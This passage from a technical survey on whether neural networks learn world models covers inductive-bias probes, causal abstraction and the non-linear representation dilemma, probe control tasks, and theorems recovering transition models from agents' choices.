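The simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions, with a log of steps left, steps right and pauses. The procedure is:

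1. Toss a coin for each position to label it 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 logs, each with the label of its final position.
3. Record the labels that this copy gives to new logs.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

If the network generalises by position, two new logs that end at the same position should get the same label every time. Logs that end at different positions should agree only by chance. The two scores are

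R = P(same label | same state)

D = 1 − P(same label | different states),

rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A network that gave every log the same label would get a perfect R but a D of zero.

| Network | Line, R | Line, D | Othello, R | Othello, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
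| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the pretrained networks predicted legal moves at least 99 per cent of the time. For Othello, pretraining didn't improve either of the transformer's scores. But when the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on a larger dataset to predict which player had more discs, pretraining raised its accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent. We therefore can't conclude from the low scores that the network had learned nothing useful about the board.

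Part of the explanation is that the networks tended to treat two states alike if they had the same legal next moves. The pretrained transformer's D score for Othello was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. In Myhill-Nerode terms, the networks grouped histories partly by their legal next moves instead of by all their legal continuations.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

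*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also reports a test on simulated planets. A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, learned to predict planets' positions, and its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies.

These quantities are continuous, so the probe can't simply ask whether two inputs share a state. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets D whose outputs were linear functions of the state. For each pair of inputs, they then measured how similar the answers were across all the datasets:

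I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E_D[(m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²]

Here m_D is the network after fine-tuning on D. They compared these values with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They next fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was right. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from a nearest-neighbour method that received the true state.

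A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, which complicates this test. To allow for this, the researchers included two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data. Another experiment, using two bodies of more similar mass, also failed to produce Newton's law.

A network can predict orbits without representing forces. A planet's ellipse, its position and direction on that ellipse, and the timing of the orbit determine its future as fully as its position and velocity do in Newtonian mechanics. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training. When a network could use 100 positions, linear probes explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the ellipse's parameters and about 90 per cent of the variance in force. When it could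 use only two, they explained about 90 per cent for the ellipse and 99.9 per cent for force. The longer context gave better predictions, so learning forces was not the best way to do the task.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the original failure to dividing each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. In the original network, a linear probe on the token vectors explained only 86 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. But their task was easier, because every sun had the same mass and the force on a planet therefore depended only on its position. They also relied on linear probes and did not test whether their networks would apply Newton's law to new tasks.

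### No known limit forbids the right model

The walker on a line is the clearest case. The walker's position depends only on counts, like the vacuum's column in a log of compass moves, so a transformer with suitable weights can track it over sequences of any length. The seating puzzles have at most 64 states, one for each subset of the six possible arrangements.

Manhattan is less simple, but its routes have fewer than 100 moves, so the TC0 limit doesn't apply. Merrill and Sabharwal's first construction for tracking the state of an automaton would need 33 layers for 100 moves, and two of the taxi networks had 48 layers. Those networks might still be unable to track every route, because the construction combines summaries of stretches of the route, and a fully general summary would have to record where the moves lead from each of 4,580 intersections. That takes about 56,000 bits, and a vector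 of 1,600 32-bit numbers holds only 51,200. Shorter summaries may well be enough, because most of Manhattan is a regular grid and the network is given the origin.

A 1967 result by Gold, which Balogh and Jelasity cite, doesn't rule out learning the taxi map from legal routes. It implies that no method can learn every regular language (the kind that finite automata recognise) exactly from legal examples alone. But it doesn't apply to a finite collection of languages, and there are only finitely many possible maps with 4,580 intersections.

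Later experiments support an explanation based on training and data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained 48-layer transformers with 88 million parameters on the same random walks, for six passes through the data instead of one. Ordinary next-token training gave a compression score of 0.65, and 85 per cent of routes were valid with detours at three quarters of the moves. They then added a second training objective, in which a small auxiliary network predicted the transformer's next final-layer state from its current one and the next token. The compression score rose to 0.71, and the share of valid routes rose to 95 per cent.

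The auxiliary network is used only during training, so the same transformer could have had the better weights all along, but ordinary training did not find them. Teoh and colleagues tested on shorter routes than Vafa and colleagues did, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. They also found that adding layers helped substantially while adding width made almost no difference, as in the experiments on shuffled objects.

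Changing the objective helped much less on shortest routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers to predict several future moves and to match their own later states. Compression rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. The choice of training routes therefore seems to matter more than the objective.

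### Wrong turns with a right map

Vafa and colleagues prefer tests of behaviour partly because such tests work on any kind of model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* adds that ordinary probes can pick up information the model doesn't use, and that their results are sensitive to how researchers label the state. The inductive-bias probe depends only on which inputs share a state.

The opposing argument is that a model can fail even if it has a world model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares such a model to a driver who has a map but fails to get home because it is slightly inaccurate. Another driver might get home without a map, just by turning right at every corner.

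In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan and intervened on its activations. They found that it represents intersections and streets, tracks its position and uses a kind of compass that points towards the destination. They trace its failures to superposition, in which a network represents many features along overlapping directions. The features for different intersections interfere with one another, so the network sometimes misidentifies its position on an otherwise accurate map.

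Beckmann and colleagues also found that the network groups its representations of intersections with the same legal moves, so it can still choose a legal next move if it confuses two of them. The researchers who ran the inductive-bias experiments found a similar grouping in other networks and took it as a sign that those networks had not learned the full state, but the Manhattan network has both the grouping and a map.

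Failing the compression test rules out the claim that a network's upper layers use only the state a probe reads and that this state is always correct. If both were true, two histories with the same readout would produce identical predictions, and the network would pass. A failure therefore means either that the readout is wrong at some point after one of the histories, or that the output also depends on something else. For the random-walk network, the probe's readout was the wrong intersection about 1 per cent of the time. Over hundreds of moves per pair, that error rate could account for all the compression failures, even if the network always used its map. Running the probe on the pairs that fail would show whether the network had the wrong position when its predictions diverged.

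## Readouts powerful enough to find any algorithm

Most of the limits so far apply to the network. The tools researchers use to read a network also compute, and a powerful enough tool can find a world model in a network that hasn't learned one.

### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Each intermediate value in the algorithm has to correspond to some part of the network's activations, and changing those activations has to affect the output in the same way as changing that value in the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a circuit that reads four bits. The circuit checks whether the first two bits match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results match. The final answer is yes exactly when the number of 1s is even,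 so the circuit computes parity.

They also give a small network that implements the circuit. When the inputs are bits, it simplifies to

```
p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
q = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) + ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
output = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. So p is 0 if the first two bits match and 1 if they differ, and the same holds for q and the last two. The output is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd.

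The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is 1101 and the source is 0100. In the base, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is odd. In the source, the first pair doesn't match. If we put the source's result for the first pair into the base run, the circuit has two mismatches and its answer changes to even. To do the same in the network, we copy the two ReLU values that make up p from the source run into the base run. This makes p and q both 1 and changes the output to 0, which matches the circuit's answer.

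Trained networks rarely keep a value in its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, φ, an invertible function that turns the activations at one layer into a new list of coordinates. They copy some coordinates from the source run, convert the list back with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts φ until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The score, called intervention accuracy here, is the share of held-out interventions that produce the predicted output.

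### A map that runs the algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is nearly empty if φ can be any invertible function. Almost any network that solves a task then passes the test for every algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The activations at every layer determine the input.
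- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on how much information a single real number can hold. Because the inputs are countable, φ can give each input its own number in every coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the whole input.

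Suppose a network finds parity by counting 1s and never compares pairs of bits, but its activations still determine the whole string. To test it for the circuit, a researcher copies the first coordinate from the run on 0100 into the run on 1101. The first coordinate of the new list identifies 0100, and the others identify 1101. No ordinary input produces this mixed list, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activations, including ones that make the network output "even", which is the circuit's answer. φ⁻¹ can be defined to give the circuit's answer for every other pair of inputs in the same way, so the network passes the test even though only the map compares pairs of bits.

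The small network above doesn't meet the second assumption, because its first layer gives 00 and 11 the same activations. Language models almost surely do meet it in exact arithmetic, because they give different prompts different activations.

### Aligning untrained networks

The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They also tried networks that don't solve the task, which the theorem doesn't cover.

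In one task, a three-layer network received four short vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. This is the four-bit circuit with vectors in place of bits. With a nonlinear φ, intervention accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. With a linear φ, it fell sharply in the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the algorithm's intermediate values were no longer there. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing.

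Every kind of map stayed near 50 per cent accuracy for one algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step. A nonlinear map trained on 1.28 million examples never exceeded 55 per cent even on those examples, but when trained on only 1,000 it exceeded 99 per cent on them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to fit the complicated function in their proof.

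They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a nonlinear map, intervention accuracy was 100 per cent on models with random weights, at all four sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. For the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000.

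These results show that a trained intervention can have the same weakness as a powerful probe. The Othello interventions are less exposed to this problem because researchers fitted the probe directions to the board rather than to the network's outputs.

### Parity from raw bits

Suppose a network copies its four input bits, and a researcher wants to know whether its activations represent their parity. A linear readout computes a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant, and outputs "odd" if the result is positive. It can't get every string right, because the results for the even strings 0000 and 1100 have the same total as those for the odd strings 1000 and 0100. If both odd strings give positive results, at least one of the even strings must too. For the same reason, no linear probe could work out a disc's colour in Othello from its owner and whose turn it was. A linear readout can get at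 most 11 of the 16 strings right, for example by outputting "odd" whenever there is at most one 1.

The small network above, used as a probe, gets all 16 right with only six hidden units. The researcher would conclude that the copying network represents parity, but the probe computed the parity.

A claim about a network therefore needs a limit on the readout. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg already require, for a learned world model, that no function as simple as the readout can compute the state from the raw input. Complexity classes can make "as simple as" precise. Sutter and colleagues define a version of their test that allows only maps from a chosen family, which could be a complexity class. The table shows what different readouts can compute from the raw input at every length.

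| Readout | Majority | Parity | Five shuffled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | no | no |
| Constant depth, no threshold gates (AC0) | no | no | no |
| Fixed number of layers (TC0) | yes | yes | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Recurrent | yes | yes | yes |

If a readout recovers a state from a network's activations at every length, and the table's entry for that state is "no", the network must have done part of the computation. If the entry is "yes", the readout could have done all of it. Linear readouts and AC0 can each compute something the other can't. A linear readout can compute majority, which AC0 can't compute at every length, while AC0 can compute the parity of any fixed number of bits, which a linear readout can't do even for two.

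For a transformer of fixed depth, restricting the readout to TC0 is not strict enough. The transformer is itself in TC0, so another TC0 readout could compute from the raw input anything that a TC0 readout finds in the activations. To credit the transformer with any of the computation, a researcher needs a weaker readout, such as a linear one or a decision tree of fixed depth.

At a fixed length, such as four bits, these classes don't distinguish between readouts. The readout then has to be limited by its number of layers and units, and compared with the same readout trained on the raw input. The headroom calculation for Othello used a similar comparison.

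### The case for linear readouts

Linearity is the most common limit, partly because a later layer can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Geiger and colleagues list many tasks in which researchers have located causal variables with linear maps, including arithmetic, factual recall and game playing. They also cite evidence that variables found this way help predict how a model behaves on new versions of a task. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. They say this inclines them towards linear representations, but that they can't justify the intuition formally.

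One objection is that networks may store information nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks encoded each symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its position as the vector's length. A linear map can't separate symbols stored this way. But Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Some features in these models, such as the days of the week, lie on a circle, but a linear map can still isolate the plane containing the circle. Linearity also depends on which variable the researcher chooses to read, as the switch from disc colours to "mine" and "yours" showed for Othello-GPT.

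A more serious objection is that a linear map can find a feature that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a false grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A language model doesn't follow this rule. But one direction in its activations may separate "man" from "woman", and an unrelated direction may push the next verb towards "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the verb plural, as if the model followed the rule.

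The paper proves that such maps exist whenever the two directions separate their cases clearly enough, and it found one for this rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. It also tested a more plausible feature, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, removing the carry should change the answer to 81. Rotations of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B failed to isolate a carry, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded using only two dimensions. Deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This suggests they aren't necessary for addition, although language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

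One could also limit how much a map can stretch the activations, since the proof depends on amplifying a small difference. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does this in its definition of a representation, which allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Such a limit can't exclude every false feature, because *Parasite Features* proves a similar theorem, under stricter conditions, for rotations, which don't stretch the activations at all.

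### Control tasks

Another remedy is to measure how much a probe can achieve by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probes to predict these labels. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the label for each word. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

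| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorising. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, nonlinear probes remained the most accurate even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. They concluded that their simplest probes could not extract some of the syntax in ELMo's activations.

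Researchers still use control tasks, and a good one tests for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeds more often at some positions than others, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls.

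Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe scored 74 per cent on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the study, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

The opposite error occurs when a probe computes a simple rule, because control tasks only detect memorisation. For example, a probe with 20 hidden units can compute the parity of 20 raw bits, but it can't memorise random labels for all of the roughly one million 20-bit strings. It would look highly selective even though the probe, rather than the model, computed the parity.

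### Whether a map works on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction without requiring linear maps. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. They accept even the unrestricted class as a minimal definition, because the map lets a researcher control the network's output in terms of the algorithm. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs.

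They add that the maps in the theorem are hard to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. The networks did fail to learn the map for the algorithm that copies the first vector, but the maps Sutter and colleagues learned for other algorithms were often nearly perfect, including on held-out examples from untrained networks.

A stricter test supports the defence better. In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no working map for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, a nonlinear map still worked perfectly and a linear one worked fairly well. The earlier success on the untrained model therefore probably depended on familiar names.

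Testing on new inputs would not reveal that the parity probe is doing the computation itself, however. The probe implements the correct rule, so it works on every string of the right length, whether or not the network has computed anything. Running the same probe on the raw bits would reveal the problem, because it would succeed without the network.

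## Agents whose behaviour must encode a model of their environment

Studying only a system's choices, and ignoring its activations, avoids the problem of overly powerful readouts. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind about agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. If an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. The theorem shows what a successful agent must have learned, whatever its architecture, whereas expressivity theorems limit what a network can compute.

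### What the theorem assumes and proves

Suppose the robot vacuum now chooses its own moves and always observes its square and heading. In one state, it faces the edge of a rug, and F takes it onto the rug 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise, its wheels slip and it stays where it is.

The theorem relies on these definitions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. A transition probability p is the chance that a given action in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
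- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A composite goal lists several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.
- A policy is a rule that picks one action for each combination of goal and history.

An agent satisfies a regret bound with failure rate δ if, for every composite goal of depth up to n,

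P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest success probability of any policy).

If the best possible policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. For n > 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone then determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the rug, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 201 gives an estimate within 0.048 of the true value. Raising δ to 0.9 widens the margin to 0.145. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.005, the first agent's margin is 0.007, which is larger than p, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

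Richens and colleagues call the full set of estimates a world model, as is common in research on agents. This report uses "transition model" instead, because the estimates describe what each move would do from every place, which a world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense does not.

### One choice between two goals

To estimate p for the rug, a researcher offers the vacuum a composite goal with two branches:

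- turn left first, then drive at the rug ten times and get onto it at most k times
- turn right first, then drive at the rug ten times and get onto it more than k times.

The vacuum has to return to its starting state between attempts. It can always do so eventually, and there is no time limit, so the outcome depends only on chance in the ten attempts.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first move |
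|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left at k = 3, so the estimate is 3/10. This is exactly right only by chance, because any p between about 0.26 and 0.35 produces the same switch. More attempts narrow this range.

A less reliable agent may switch at the wrong place. With δ = 0.5, it may turn left at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, or turn right at k = 3, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. Its first switch can therefore be at k = 2, 3 or 4.

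The researcher needs only the vacuum's first move for each k, so the vacuum never has to make the ten attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition model. If an outcome is certain or impossible, a single-attempt goal is enough to recover its probability exactly, because an agent with any δ below 1 cannot choose a branch that is certain to fail.

### Agents with single-step goals

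The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth one. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about myopic agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. These agents only have to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal. If all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects. No procedure can therefore narrow down the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's policy.

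The taxi networks received one destination per route, which is a goal of depth one, so their success does not imply that they learned the map of Manhattan. Othello-GPT receives no goal, so the theorem does not apply to it either.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent first observed between 500 and 10,000 random moves. With goals of depth up to 600, the mean error of the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. The error for the most experienced agents fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.032 with depth 100, and hardly changed at greater depths.

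All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked well when an agent's average failure rate was low.

But these agents already had explicit transition models, which they estimated from the random moves and used for planning, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. It does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model learn one anyway. The remaining error at large depths probably comes mostly from the agents' own models.

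### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent has a deterministic policy and observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

A policy that makes random choices must have δ below 1/2. Otherwise the agent could toss a fair coin between the two branches every time, which is always at least half as good as the best choice and reveals nothing about p. The error bound is also looser. With m attempts, it is

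|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For the rug, with 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.074 instead of 0.048.

In the result for hidden states, one can recover the transition probabilities from the agent's policy even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because Cifuentes still defines the goals in terms of the true states. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the rug and drive at it ten times, without knowing that it has done so. After the first move, no policy does better than moving at random, so the agent only needs to know which branch is more likely to succeed.

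If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if succeeding slowly counted for less than succeeding quickly.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains why recovery fails when success depends on observations. Different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so we cannot infer from an agent's success which of them is real. Success does require memory, because the agent's internal state must differ between histories that call for clearly different predictions, if the tasks test those predictions.

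Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The composite goal in the ten-attempt example lists all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures across its two branches. A simpler one lists only two sequences, such as one success or a run of failures. If p = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices alone imply that p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

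### How much competence the theorem demands

The regret bound has to hold for every goal up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no imperfect agent can satisfy it at all depths. An agent that is 99 per cent as good as the best policy at some goal is only about half as good at a longer goal that requires it to do the same thing 69 times. With enough repetitions, it falls below any fixed fraction of the best policy's performance.

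The argument covers deterministic agents without memory and assumes that the agent acts the same way in each repetition as it did when given the goal on its own. It weakens the claim by Richens and colleagues that a high failure rate still allows an arbitrarily accurate estimate if n is large enough, since a real agent's failure rate is likely to rise with n. It does not contradict the theorem, which fixes n in advance.

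One response is to require competence only on average. Nayebi proves that a low average failure rate on the goals used for extraction is enough, even for policies that make random choices. One version of the bound on the average error is about 1.73/√m + 1.5δ, plus a term of order 1/m, where m is the number of attempts and δ is now the average failure rate. Unlike in the original theorem, the part that depends on δ does not shrink as the goals get longer, so an average failure rate of 4 per cent allows an error of 0.06 however long the goals are.

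Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. If an agent has a failure rate below 1/2 on goals that isolate one transition, the error for that transition is of order 1/m + δ, however badly the agent does elsewhere. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when its task depended on transitions that had failed. The test requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it can be used to check an agent's knowledge but not to learn how an unfamiliar environment works.

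Richens and colleagues also prove that behaviour can be misleading when nobody has checked the agent's competence. If an agent does badly in the real environment, it is possible to construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal, so a researcher who assumed competence would infer the wrong model of the environment. They point out that the procedure can still recover an agent's own mistaken model, provided the agent acts consistently with it.

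### Where the transition model might be

Because the extraction procedure uses no trained readout, the recovered model cannot be something that only a readout learned. But recovering a model from behaviour does not show where the network stores it or whether a linear probe could find it.

Richens and colleagues argue that the activations must encode the model, because the policy is a function of them, but this is true only of the activations across many runs. In each run, the agent has to settle one comparison, such as whether more than three successes are likelier than three or fewer, and the activations need not contain the probability itself or anything about the rest of the room. That information may be spread across the weights and affect the activations only when a goal requires it.

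An agent could store the right action for every goal and history in a huge table. Such an agent would satisfy the theorem, and the procedure would recover accurate probabilities from it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition excludes such tables, so an agent can satisfy the theorem without having a world model in their sense. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan. An agent with a good model may also plan badly, in which case a probe could find knowledge that its choices do not reveal.

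In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), agents walked down a corridor to a fork, where they had to go up or down. In half of the episodes the up and down controls were swapped, and the agents had to discover this for themselves. The paper proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both cases must have different memory states for them at the fork.

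Results from linear probes on trained agents were consistent with this. On the first visit to the fork, before the agents could have noticed a swap, the probes did no better than chance. On later visits they identified the swap 97 to 100 per cent of the time in agents with memory, but 50 per cent of the time in an agent without it. A small nonlinear network also predicted the next position at the fork from the memory of one recurrent agent. Its error was 17 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common position. With success rates of 75 to 88 per cent, these agents were not close to optimal, so the results illustrate the theorem but it does not strictly apply to them.

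### When an agent has to track the state

If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through every list of swaps in a single pass. Together with the regret bound, this suggests a limit on agents, though Richens and colleagues do not draw this inference.

Suppose a ball is under one of five opaque cups. The agent knows where it starts, and the goal is to carry out a given list of swaps and then lift the cup covering the ball. Nothing is random, so a deterministic agent either always succeeds at a particular goal or always fails. To satisfy the bound with any δ below 1, it must therefore find the ball after every list. A fixed-depth transformer that uses one pass per action cannot do this for lists of every length unless TC0 = NC1, although a large enough network can do it for lists up to a fixed length.

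An agent that fails to satisfy the bound may still have a transition model. The network might represent the effect of each individual swap correctly but lose track of the ball over a long list of swaps. The extraction procedure might recover those effects, because the goals it uses require no tracking after the first action.

If the cups are transparent, the agent can see the ball and doesn't need to track it. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that in a known environment with a fully observed state, a policy can depend on just the current state and the task. History is still useful in an unfamiliar environment, because the agent can learn how the environment works from earlier moves. Even when the state is fully observed, an agent with a sequence of sub-goals may also have to remember which ones it has completed.
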